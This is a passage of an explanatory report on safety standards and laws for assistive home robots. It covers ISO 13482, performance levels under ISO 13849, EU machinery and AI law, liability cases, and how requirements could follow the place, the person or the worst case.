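Experience will correct a severity number that is too high much faster than one that is too low, because the robot will make pointless detours every day and its owner will soon complain. A number that is too low goes unnoticed until the first injury. If the chance of a scald is 1 in 100,000 per trip and a household's robot makes 20 trips a day, the first scald would take almost 14 years on average. A manufacturer with 10,000 such robots in use could expect two scalds a day, but it can correct the number only if people report the scalds.

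## What standards and laws require in each setting

Standards and laws set minimum safety requirements for robots, and the ones that apply depend on what the robot is for and where it works. Committees of experts write standards, and following them is usually voluntary. Laws are binding, but they tend to state broad aims, such as preventing injuries from moving parts, and leave numerical limits to standards. In the European Union, a product that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law.

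### One arm, five sets of rules

A mobile robot that carries parts to an assembly line counts as an industrial robot, but ISO/TR 23482-2, ISO's guidelines on applying the service robot standard, classes the same machine as a "mobile servant robot" if it fetches and carries in a household (ISO, 2019). The table covers one light arm in five uses.

| Where the arm works | What it does | Main safety standard | People the rules have in mind |
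|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Loads parts into a machine | ISO 10218:2025 | Trained workers |
| Home or hotel | Fetches drinks | ISO 13482 | Anyone, of any age or ability |
| Rehabilitation clinic | Moves a stroke patient's arm | IEC 80601-2-78 | Patients and clinicians |
| Kitchen | Stirs and chops, as a household appliance | IEC 60335 series | Members of the household |
| Playroom | Plays with a child | Toy safety standards | Children under 14 |

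In a factory, ISO 10218 divides the safety work between the robot's manufacturer and the integrator, the company that installs it. The integrator assesses the actual workplace, including the layout, the tool on the arm and the people who will stand next to the robot. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition sorts robots into classes and distinguishes types of collaborative task, which allows more precise risk assessments. A home normally has no integrator, so the manufacturer has to assess the risks without knowing who lives there.

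IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots that treat, assess or compensate for a patient's impaired movement. It builds on the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires manufacturers to identify a device's *essential performance*, meaning any function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. If a robot arm is holding up a patient's weak limb, letting go could be such a loss. EU medical device law requires designers to consider the medical and physical condition of the intended users, explicitly including disabled people.

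The international and European versions of the appliance standard IEC 60335-1 treat disabled people differently. Under the international version, the instructions have traditionally stated that the appliance is not intended for people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities unless somebody supervises or instructs them. Under the European version, designers of many appliances have to account for use by such people, and by children from the age of eight, with supervision or instruction.

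A manufacturer has some freedom to choose among these rules. If a robot could belong to more than one type, ISO leaves the manufacturer to define its type, intended use and limits of use. A robot that serves food and dispenses a patient's medication has to meet both machinery and medical standards. But a company could try to avoid medical rules by selling a feeding arm as a convenience for anybody who wants to eat while working, even if most of its buyers were paralysed. The company would still have to consider foreseeable misuse, and a regulator might not accept its description.

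Software can also change a robot's category. If somebody installs an app that makes a non-medical robot do a medical task, ISO expects whoever made the change to carry out a new risk assessment. A family that downloads such an app is unlikely to know this.

### Research laboratories

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes machines specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. The exclusion would cover a prototype arm that a doctoral student assembles for a year of experiments, but probably not a robot that a company sells off the shelf to many universities, even if all its customers were researchers.

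Other rules still protect people in the laboratory. Workplace safety law gives the university duties to its employees, and an ethics committee normally has to approve experiments with volunteers. These committees are experienced with consent forms and medical risks but may have no member who can check whether a robot's stop function is reliable enough.

The law is less clear when a prototype leaves the laboratory. The exclusion mentions only laboratories, and the regulation counts as a manufacturer anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A university that takes a robot arm it built to a paralysed man's home could therefore owe him all the duties of a manufacturer. But the regulation defines "putting into service" as the first use of a machine for its intended purpose, and it is debatable whether a five-day trial of a prototype counts. If the arm has a medical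 purpose, the trial may also need approval as a clinical investigation.

### The risk graph

Many robots have a function that detects a person and stops the motors. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine control systems, grades how reliable such a *safety function* must be. The grade is called the *required performance level* and runs from a, the least demanding, to e.

An assessor finds the level with a *risk graph*, a branching diagram with three steps. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, explains the two choices at each step:

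- The injury is either slight, meaning normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal.
- Exposure to the hazard is either seldom or short, or else frequent or long.
- Avoiding the hazard or limiting the harm is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible.

The summary *ISO 13849-1:2023* lists the eight combinations of the three choices in a table. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) gives the failure rates that separate the levels.

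| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level | Dangerous failures must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | Possible | a | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Slight | Rare | Scarcely possible | b | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c | 3 in 1 million hours |
| Serious | Rare | Possible | c | 3 in 1 million hours |
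| Serious | Rare | Scarcely possible | d | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e | 1 in 10 million hours |

In a dangerous failure, the safety function no longer protects anyone. For example, a relay may stick so that the motors keep running after the sensor has detected a person. The failure injures someone only if they are in the way at the time.

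Suppose a slow, padded robot in a laboratory could at worst bruise a technician, who watches two test runs a week and can easily step aside. The function that detects him and stops the robot needs level a. In a home, the same robot works beside an 84-year-old woman for much of the day. She cannot step aside, and she may break a hip if it knocks her over, so the function needs level e, where the limit on dangerous failures is a thousand times stricter than at level a.

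A fleet of 10,000 robots that each run 16 hours a day operates for 58.4 million hours a year. Over that time, level a would permit up to 5,840 dangerous failures, while level e would permit fewer than six.

Changing the injury from slight to serious raises the required level by two grades, while exposure and avoidance raise it by one grade each. Frailty therefore has a large effect if it turns a bruise into a fracture. But under worst-case grading, a fall counts as serious for the technician too. The laboratory would then need level c, and the gap between the two places would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to 30.

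The required level also depends on whether exposure is rare or frequent. The 2015 edition of the standard allows the "rare" grade if a person is exposed for no more than a twentieth of the operating time and no more than once every 15 minutes. If a tea robot spends two minutes beside a woman's armchair on each of 20 trips a day, she is exposed for 40 minutes out of 16 hours, or about 4%. Her exposure counts as rare, so the stop function needs level d instead of e. A feeding arm is within her reach for nearly all of its operating time, so its stop function needs level e.

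The graph determines how often the stop function may fail, but one that works as designed can still miss people. A sensor at waist height, for example, may never detect someone lying on the floor. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* reports that the 2023 edition requires a detailed specification of each safety function, including the event that triggers it and the reaction that brings about the safe state. Writing this specification gives designers an occasion to consider a person on the floor, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

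Cameras that use AI make this problem larger. Suppose a camera system misses one approaching person in every 1,000, and people approach the robot 20 times a day. It would miss someone every 50 days on average. A robot that runs 16 hours a day and meets level e would have a dangerous failure less than once in 1,700 years. The first figure is for missed people and the second is for broken components, but the robot keeps moving in both cases.

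### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside industry and medicine. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers robots that improve users' quality of life "irrespective of age or capability". According to its summary, there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on impact injuries, such as pain or injury limits, at the time. Manufacturers therefore had to design for users of any age without agreed force limits even for healthy adults. ISO published contact limits for industrial robots in 2016.

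BSI's *Robotics*, a proposal page from the British standards body, gives the reasons for the revision. The service robot market was young in 2014, so the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot. Its requirements also didn't fully reflect which components manufacturers could buy.

The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in both personal and professional service. ISO removed the clauses on robots that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. The standard still excludes robot toys, medical devices, flying robots and any robot faster than 20 km/h. The 2014 edition also covers harm to pets and property in some cases, but the draft is mainly limited to human safety.

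Some categories in the draft depend on the user. For example, it defines a low-power wearable robot as one that the user can overpower. A motorised knee brace might meet this definition on a healthy man of 30, who can hold his leg straight against the motor, but not on a woman with weak thigh muscles.

The draft refers to other standards for many of its numbers, and a footnote tells manufacturers who use two of these to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of the two, ISO 13855, assumes that people walk towards a machine at 1.6 m/s, so a robot that takes half a second to stop has to detect an adult at least 0.8 metres away, before any extra allowance. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time and would hit the robot before it stopped.

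The footnote leaves the manufacturer to find better data. It also isn't attached to the reference to ISO 13854, which sets minimum gaps to prevent crushing, even though the gap needed depends on body size too.

To set performance levels, the ISO draft has manufacturers determine severity, the probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance, whereas the risk graph uses exposure instead of probability. The change could help distinguish between two robots that stand beside an armchair all day, one that hardly ever moves and one that keeps swinging its arm over the person's lap. Exposure is the same for both, but an accident with the second is more likely.

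Anyone can count the hours a person spends near a robot, but estimating the probability of an accident requires data that few homes record. A binding annex of the draft sets performance requirements for safety functions, and another gives a worked example. Where ISO 13482 differs from a general standard such as ISO 13849-1, ISO 13482 takes precedence.

ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. A search in December 2026 found no sign of publication since, so the 2014 edition still appears to be current. A company launching a home humanoid now would therefore work from a standard that ISO wrote when almost nobody sold them.

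Standards committees can get only partial help from research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer covered standards, cybersecurity or ethics, and the research was slow to incorporate changes in key safety standards.

### A high-risk and a low-risk servant robot

The guidelines for the 2014 edition include worked examples of two mobile servant robots, one high-risk and one low-risk, each with its own risk assessment and safety-related control system. ISO observes that personal care robots touch people more often than industrial robots do, and that this is partly why manufacturers had tended to make low-risk ones.

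Two hypothetical robots illustrate the difference between the classes. The high-risk robot weighs 60 kg, moves at 1 m/s and uses an arm to carry hot food. The low-risk one weighs 4 kg, moves at 0.3 m/s and only shows messages on a screen.

| | High-risk robot | Low-risk robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of movement | 30 J | 0.18 J |
| Likely injury from a collision | Serious | Slight |
| Possible levels for the stop function | c to e | a to c |

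The smaller robot carries less than a hundredth of the energy, so its designers can use a simpler and cheaper control system. This is sensible for collisions, but even a light robot can trip a woman on her way to the toilet if it stands knee-high in a dark hallway. She could break her hip as easily as if the larger robot had pushed her.

The robot is already standing still, so a better stop function would not prevent this fall. The robot would need to park away from her route or switch on a light when it detects her. Assessors could miss this hazard if they start from the robot's mass and speed, but they would probably find it if they start from the woman's walk to the toilet.

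### Vulnerable people in EU law

Several EU laws apply to assistive robots, and their dates are spread over almost four years.

| Law | Applies from | Relevance for vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Assessors must consider the risk to children, older people and disabled people |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation that exploits a person's age or disability |
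| New Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Courts consider the specific needs of the intended users |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Instructions, stops and controls must suit the people who use the machine |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Providers must consider effects on vulnerable groups |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 | As above |
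| AI requirements within machinery law | 2 August 2028 | To reflect those in the AI Act |

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, sets no force limits for frail people or anyone else and leaves them to standards. Designers have to allow for differences in users' size, strength and stamina. Instructions for non-professional users must be worded to suit the general education and judgement that the manufacturer can reasonably expect of them. Manufacturers also have to prevent psychological stress from interaction with the machine.

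Some of the regulation's general requirements matter most to people who depend on a robot. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. A machine can go without an emergency stop if having one would not reduce the risk. After a power failure, a machine must not drop anything it is holding. A transfer robot that goes limp while carrying a woman would break this rule, but one that slowly sets her down might comply.

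An EU regulation requires machines whose behaviour evolves by itself to have control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. These records could help investigators find out why a robot failed to stop, but the regulation reserves them for national authorities that check compliance, so an injured user might need another legal route to get them.

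Many household robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, because it excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. Those rules also cover safety, and the General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps in them for consumer products. Of these laws, that regulation most explicitly requires assessors to consider vulnerable consumers, but it does not require a product to be equally safe for all of them.

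In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and took machinery out of the main part of the Act. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes this change as a late and contentious amendment.

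Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The Commission's new requirements must reflect this duty, but until they apply, no matching AI-specific obligation covers the AI in a robot that falls under machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French occupational safety organisation, points out that the existing safety requirements still apply in full.

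Much will depend on what counts as a *safety component*. The 2026 amendment limits the term "safety function" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI that only assists users or adds convenience. A camera system that detects people and stops the arm is clearly a safety component. A language model that decides where to put a walking frame looks like user assistance, although a bad decision could leave the owner stranded. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that a system can still qualify if its failure endangers people's health, so the model's status is open to argument.

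By contrast, a companion robot that analyses a woman's face to tell whether she is lonely performs emotion recognition. The AI Act generally treats this as a high-risk use, so the robot must meet the full requirements from December 2027. The law may therefore regulate how a robot assesses her mood more strictly than how it decides whether to move her frame.

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury. It covers software as well as physical products. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the specific needs of the product's intended users. A stop button that requires a firm push could be defective on a robot for people with weak hands, even if it would be acceptable on one for warehouse workers. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so, which could include a fall-detection robot missing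 a fall. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but usually not ordinary distress, such as a child's grief over a robot that stops working.

### The United States, Japan, China and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general law on home robots. Its standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218. Following it is voluntary, although employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical robots, such as powered exoskeletons, before they reach the market. An ordinary consumer robot normally needs no approval, but its maker must report certain dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. A robot that fetches objects for disabled people could count as a medical device or a consumer product, depending mostly on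 what its maker claims it does.

A Japanese government-funded programme developed tests for care robots while ISO was writing the 2014 standard, and Japanese products were among the first to receive certificates. One was Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that separates and becomes a wheelchair. The user doesn't have to be lifted from bed to chair, so there is no risk of the robot dropping them during a lift.

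China has adopted the 2014 standard as a recommended national standard. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that industry experts and regulators want clear ethical boundaries for humanoid robots that offer emotional companionship.

In July 2025, the UK's Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report on socially assistive robots. Its main finding is that the UK has no clear framework for care robots in people's homes, according to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*. The report argues that the standards for industrial and hospital robots don't adequately cover places with children, pets and untrained users. Its nine recommendations include a dedicated regulator and legally binding home safety standards based on models such as ISO 13482.

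General laws on machinery, consumer products and liability still apply to care robots in Britain. The report's examples are also low-risk devices, such as the talking companion ElliQ and smart speakers. A gap in the rules matters more for a robot that lifts or feeds people.

The rules even differ within the UK. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the 2026 changes to EU machinery law apply in Northern Ireland under its post-Brexit arrangements. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet the EU's future AI requirements to sell a robot in Belfast but not to sell the same robot in Birmingham.

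### The eggshell-skull rule

Courts in English-speaking countries have long applied the *eggshell-skull rule*, under which someone who is legally responsible for an injury must answer for its full extent, even if the victim had a condition that made it far worse than anyone could have expected. So if a robot injures an unusually fragile person, its maker can't defend itself by arguing that a normal person would have had only a bruise.

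In the American case Vosburg v. Putney (1891), a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate's shin. The leg already had an infection, and the classmate lost the use of it. The boy who kicked him was liable for the whole injury. In the English case Smith v Leech Brain (1962), a drop of molten metal burned a factory worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already abnormal, and the worker died. His employer was liable for the death, although nobody would have predicted it from a small burn.

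A rule that makes a manufacturer pay for each victim's full loss can strengthen its incentive to protect frail users. Suppose a fault injures 90 healthy people, who lose €1,000 each, and ten frail people, who lose €100,000 each. Under this rule, the company owes €1.09 million. If it owed every victim only what a healthy person would have lost, it would owe €100,000 and have much less reason to fix the fault.

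The rule is of limited use as a guide to design, however, because it determines only how much a party must pay once a court has found that party responsible. If a robot was not defective and its maker took reasonable care, the victim's fragility does not create liability. The law does not require designers to make every robot safe for the most fragile person imaginable.

Courts also reduce the award if the person would soon have suffered the same loss anyway. Lawyers call this the *crumbling-skull* principle. For example, a robot might break a woman's hip, forcing her to move into care. If her dementia would probably have led to the same move within a year, the robot's maker may owe her only for moving a year earlier. The counterfactual account of harm leads to the same result.

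Compensation is also a poor measure of severity because lost earnings make up a large part of many awards, and a retired woman has none. A broken leg that keeps a young engineer off work for a year could cost the manufacturer more than the retired woman's death. A company that used expected compensation to measure severity in its motion planner might therefore send the robot closer to her than to the engineer.

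Cases about the duty of care are more useful to a designer, because they concern what somebody should have done before the accident. In Paris v Stepney Borough Council (1951), a garage worker with only one good eye was blinded when a chip of metal flew into it. His employer knew about his bad eye but had not given him goggles, which garages did not usually provide for that work. Britain's highest court found the employer negligent. A chip was no more likely to hit him in the eye than his colleagues, but losing his good eye would leave him blind, so his employer owed him more protection.

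In Haley v London Electricity Board (1965), workers had dug a trench in a pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the path as a barrier. The hammer was enough to warn people who could see, but a blind man on his way to work missed it with his stick, fell and lost his hearing. The court heard that about one Londoner in 500 was blind, and decided that the workers should have expected a blind person to come past.

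## Whether requirements should follow the place, the person or the worst case

In the garage case, the duty depended on what the employer knew about one man, while in the London case it covered any blind person who might walk by. Designers and regulators of assistive robots have a similar choice. They could design every robot for the most fragile person who might foreseeably meet it, set requirements by type of place, or let each robot adapt to whoever is present.

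### Designing for the most fragile person

Under the worst-case approach, every robot has the speed, force and warnings that suit the most fragile foreseeable person. The case for it is that almost any home will eventually include such a person, because owners age, break legs and have grandchildren. Neither the family nor the robot will reliably notice the change in time. An overly gentle robot also mostly wastes time, which is a smaller harm than the broken hip a rough one can cause. If every robot is gentle from the start, nobody has to disclose an illness or remember to change a setting.

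However, a slow robot can also lead to injuries. Zanella and colleagues put the speed limit at 0.10 m/s for a robot that could trap someone's head. At that speed, fetching something from a kitchen 10 metres away takes 200 seconds, compared with 33 seconds at 0.6 m/s. Suppose a woman with poor balance sends her robot to the kitchen 20 times a day. Once in 200 trips she gets tired of waiting and goes herself, and one in 50 of those attempts ends in a fall. The slow robot then leads to

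20 × 365 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.73 falls a year

If she never got up while waiting for the faster robot, it would have to knock her over about three times in four years to cause as many falls.

But the robot only has to be slow near her. If it travels at 0.6 m/s for 18 of the 20 metres and slows to 0.10 m/s for the two metres nearest her, the trip takes 50 seconds. To do this, it has to detect that somebody is there, which is much easier than judging how frail they are.

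Strength is a harder problem for worst-case design. ISO's clamping limit for the thigh is 220 N. If a designer halved it to protect frail people, a robot with two arms limited to 110 N each could lift about 22 kg. Lifting a 50 kg woman takes about 490 N. Contact limits concern unintended contact, and a wide, padded support can safely apply more force. But the robot then needs motors strong enough to hurt her, so her safety depends on the control system.

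There may also be no single worst case. A warning loud enough for a resident with poor hearing could startle an unsteady one into a fall. Similarly, a medicine cap that keeps out a toddler can be too hard for an older person with arthritis to open. US rules address this by requiring that, in tests of child-resistant packaging, most young children fail to open it and most adults aged 50 to 70 succeed.

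Robot makers could also use mixed test groups. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of community views on wellbeing robots, asked for extensive testing on a diverse cross-section of people.

Somebody has to decide how rare a condition can be and still count as foreseeable. Brittle bone disease affects roughly one person in 15,000 to 20,000, so 100,000 two-person homes with robots would probably include at least ten people who have it. In severe cases, ordinary handling can break a bone. A robot gentle enough for people with severe cases could do little for anybody else, so those people need individual arrangements.

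Worst-case design could also raise the price. Prather and Keller report interviews with 12 non-engineers in the United States, where a prominent worry was that humanoids would become a luxury. A safer robot does not help a disabled person on a low income who cannot afford it. The interviewees suggested rental schemes or insurance.

### Setting requirements by type of place

Places differ a lot on average, and an inspector can confirm that a robot works in a care home without seeing anyone's medical records. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that a uniform approach cannot cover such different needs. In warehouses the main concern is stability and safe lifting, while in elder care it is physical contact, emotional trust and ethics. Some standards already follow the place, such as BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a draft safety standard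 specifically for household robots.

The place also affects how many errors people can tolerate. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Suppose one mistake in 10,000 injures somebody in the factory and one in 1,000 does in the hospital. The same robot would injure someone every 100 days in the factory and every 10 days in the hospital. To limit injuries to one every ten years, it would have to act as intended 99.97% of the time in the factory and 99.997% in the hospital.

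These percentages count all mistakes equally, although most mistakes, such as a missed grasp that the robot repeats, are probably harmless. A limit on injuries, or on mistakes that could cause them, would therefore be more useful than a required success rate. Designers would also get credit for making mistakes less harmful, even if they didn't make them rarer.

The main weakness of place-based rules is that a place is only a rough guide to who is in it. In the earlier spill calculation, the woman visiting the laboratory was eight times as likely to be seriously injured as the technician visiting her home, yet rules based only on place would be stricter in the home. Frail people do visit laboratories, for example as volunteers in a trial.

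Basing requirements on the place works best where someone controls who enters, as in a factory that keeps the public out. A laboratory could switch to the rules for care homes whenever a frail volunteer takes part. A family can hardly adjust the rules in this way, because it doesn't know the health of every guest.

A robot may also change owner or address, as when a university sells a research robot to a family or a daughter takes her own robot to her father's flat. One remedy is a fresh safety check after each change. One idea from the interviews that Prather and Keller report is a renewable licence tied to continuous monitoring of the robot's performance. A licence that ended on resale would prompt the new owner to say where and with whom the robot will work. But the robot should not switch off without warning when the licence ends, since its user might rely on it to get out of bed.

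### Classifying the robot and its use

Prather and Keller's report for the humanoid study group of the IEEE, a professional engineering body, proposes something finer than place. It recommends classifying all robots, humanoid or not, by their physical capabilities, their behaviour, and the setting and people they will work with. It offers several scales as examples for a future standards committee. Two of them matter most here:

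| Level | Whom the robot must interact with | What it does after a fault, emergency stop or power loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because barriers keep people out | Cuts all power at once |
| 1 | Other robots | Applies its brakes |
| 2 | Trained people | Curls up to take less space and cover dangerous parts |
| 3 | Untrained people | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | Vulnerable people, such as children, older people and patients | Always moves in such a way that a failure would endanger nobody nearby |

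This partly solves the problem of the frail visitor. A laboratory robot is at level 2 for interaction when only researchers are present, and at level 4 when a frail volunteer joins them. The group also distinguishes between uses within the same flat. It describes the risks of a general-purpose home assistant as moderate but layered, and calls support for older and disabled people one of the highest-stakes uses.

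Level 4 still groups very different people together. A robot that is safe for a man with weak legs may not be safe for a toddler who pulls its cables. A higher level of fault response is also not always better for someone who depends on the robot. If a robot curls up after a fault while a woman is leaning on its arm, she loses her support, so brakes would be better for her.

A sublevel of level 3 comes closest to what a transfer robot needs. A robot at this sublevel keeps enough power in its joints to reach a safe state after its main power supply fails, so it could still lower a woman onto her bed.

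### Letting the robot adapt

An adaptive robot could pass a healthy visitor at normal speed and slow down for the frail owner. If it can find out enough about each person and respond correctly, this is the only one of the three approaches that can fully suit both of them, as in the earlier coffee example.

Recognising frailty is difficult. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people a robot meets are frail, and it classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would treat 80 healthy people as frail, which only wastes time, but it would also treat 20 frail people as healthy. In a home, the errors would probably fall on the same person repeatedly. A woman with osteoporosis who sits upright and talks briskly might get the faster setting on every trip, because her condition isn't visible on camera.

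The robot could adapt to her better if it had recordings of how she walks, a list of her medicines and a history of her falls. But this means collecting health data in her living room, and perhaps data on her visitors too. Adaptation can also stigmatise her. If the robot visibly slows down whenever she comes in, her guests may conclude that she is frail, and she might switch the feature off to avoid that.

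A robot can store an instruction, such as "Stay below 0.2 m/s near the armchair", instead of a diagnosis, such as "severe osteoporosis". This partly protects the person's privacy because the instruction reveals less about their health.

A better answer is for the robot to treat everyone gently by default and let a healthy adult choose a faster setting, which ends as soon as anyone else comes near. The robot has to notice a second person but doesn't need to judge anyone's health. Because everyone starts on the slow setting, using it doesn't mark anyone as frail. The robot can still fail to detect the second person, so even the faster setting needs an upper limit.

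### Safety as a relationship

Each of these approaches sets requirements for the robot alone, although its safety also depends on how people respond to it. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes this criticism of the ISO 13482 revision in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). The robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee concludes that safety emerges from this relationship and is not a fixed property of the machine.

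A robot might slow down for a woman with a walking frame. She stops to let it pass, so it stops too, and they wait for each other until her legs tire and she falls. The robot never touches her or breaks a speed limit, and a test with a healthy adult would probably not reveal the problem.

According to Lee, the revision acknowledges such hazards but has no binding pass criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. The criticism is fair in part. ISO's 2024 draft does include verification clauses for the robot's autonomous decisions and for people's awareness of the robot, and a clause on mental stress. ISO also has a separate guide to test methods, but manufacturers decide which tests they need from their own risk assessments, so two companies could test similar robots quite differently. Enforcement is mostly a matter for lawmakers, because a standards body cannot fine anyone or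 order a recall.

Lee also asks whose gait sets the baseline. The answer depends on the hazard. A robot that must stop before someone reaches it should assume a fast walker, while a robot waiting for someone to clear a doorway should assume a slow one. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in ISO 13855, a person covers two metres in 1.25 seconds, but someone using a walking frame at 0.4 m/s takes five seconds.

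Choosing such a number is partly a value judgement, since it decides who has to wait and who bears the risk. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups that make these choices.

Lee also argues against place-based rules that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic robot, because children, pets, clutter and frail residents are normal in homes. This is a good argument against a narrow list of approved homes, but a weaker one against the task-by-task limits described earlier, which still let the robot work in ordinary homes.

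If safety depends on the relationship between the person and the robot, a manufacturer might try to blame the person for an accident. To prevent this, safety tests should include the ways people actually behave, such as hesitating, leaning on the robot or ignoring it.

Researchers could use test apartments to observe whether a robot and a slow walker get stuck in a corridor. Kim, in *Evaluating the Feasibility and Usability of Human-Care Robot Services*, tested the humanoid robot Pepper with 40 older adults in an apartment of this kind in Daejeon. The study concerned usability and had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about injuries.

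### Accepting risk for independence

The obvious answer to Lee's question about who decides on an acceptable risk is the person who bears it. In 1972, the American writer Robert Perske argued that overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities takes away their dignity, an idea that became known as *dignity of risk*. Adults without disabilities may ski, ride motorcycles or live alone, and hardly anyone demands that they prove the benefits outweigh the danger. If disability does not remove this right, a disabled man may choose a robot that sometimes bumps into him rather than wait all afternoon for a carer to hand him a book.

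The law in England and Wales supports part of this view. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks the capacity to decide, and capacity depends on the particular decision. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage her savings but able to say whether she wants the robot in her bedroom.

Still, a person can hardly consent to a risk that nobody has measured. The three home trials described earlier were far too short to measure it. A manufacturer with no better data can't tell the man what he would be accepting. His consent also carries less weight if the robot is the only help a care service offers him.

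Independence can be a good reason to accept a risk, but not a risk that an easy fix would remove. Someone who wants hot coffee in bed can reasonably accept a small chance of a scald, but the cup should still have a lid.

Consent is most doubtful when a person cannot understand or remember the risk. A woman with advanced dementia may agree to a robot each morning but be terrified of it by the afternoon. Her earlier wishes and the people who know her can guide the decision, but her fear is also evidence. If she keeps pushing the robot away, the carers should stop using it with her, even if she signed a consent form years ago.

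An owner cannot accept a risk on a visitor's behalf. Suppose a man doubles his robot's speed from 0.6 to 1.2 m/s, which quadruples its kinetic energy in a collision. When his four-year-old granddaughter visits, the robot should return to the slower setting without relying on him to remember. A paid carer has more say than a child but may lose work by refusing the risk. The man's right to take risks therefore supports a faster setting only when nobody else is within the robot's reach.

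### Combining the approaches

Worst-case design makes sense for protections that have few drawbacks, such as rounded edges, lids and slow movement close to people. Duties such as supervision and clearing up are better set by place, because they depend on the organisations and people there. Adjusting the robot for an individual can then correct what a general rule would get wrong, such as the force limit for a man with brittle bones. Where the rules conflict, the stricter one should apply unless the person at risk has made an informed choice and nobody else is in danger.

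No reasonable trial before sale can show that a home robot is safe enough. If 100 homes used a robot for four months and reported no serious injuries, the maker could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one per home every ten years. A rate just under that limit could still mean almost 1,000 serious injuries a year in 10,000 homes. The maker therefore needs to release the robot gradually and learn about injuries quickly. ISO's 2024 draft has no separate clause for incident reporting or for clearing up after a spill.

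In the table below, "required" marks anything that a law, a published standard or a manufacturer's instructions already call for, although following standards is usually voluntary. "Proposed" marks anything that a named source recommends or offers as an example. "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the evidence on injuries, home trials and faults.

| Requirement | Laboratory or factory | Care home | Private home |
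|---|---|---|---|
| Contact limits | **Required** in factories under ISO 10218:2025: limits based on healthy adults. **Inference:** lower limits for frail volunteers. | **Inference:** limits from tests on older people, and slow movement near everyone until such limits exist. | **Inference:** as in a care home, plus individual limits where a doctor advises them. |
| Supervision | **Required** by Hello Robot for the Stretch RE1: an experienced researcher watches at all times. | **Inference:** staff nearby who have practised stopping the robot and freeing a resident. | **Proposed** in Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*: people can interrupt anything the robot does. **Inference:** a stop this user can operate, and a helper present for lifting. |
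| Behaviour after a fault | **Required** for machinery in the EU: a power failure must not make it drop its load. **Inference:** brakes are often enough for a fixed arm, if people can free a trapped hand. | **Proposed** by Prather and Keller: the robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state. **Inference:** it supports the resident and calls staff. | **Proposed** by Prather and Keller: reserve power to reach a safe state. **Inference:** the robot finishes or reverses a transfer, then calls for help. |
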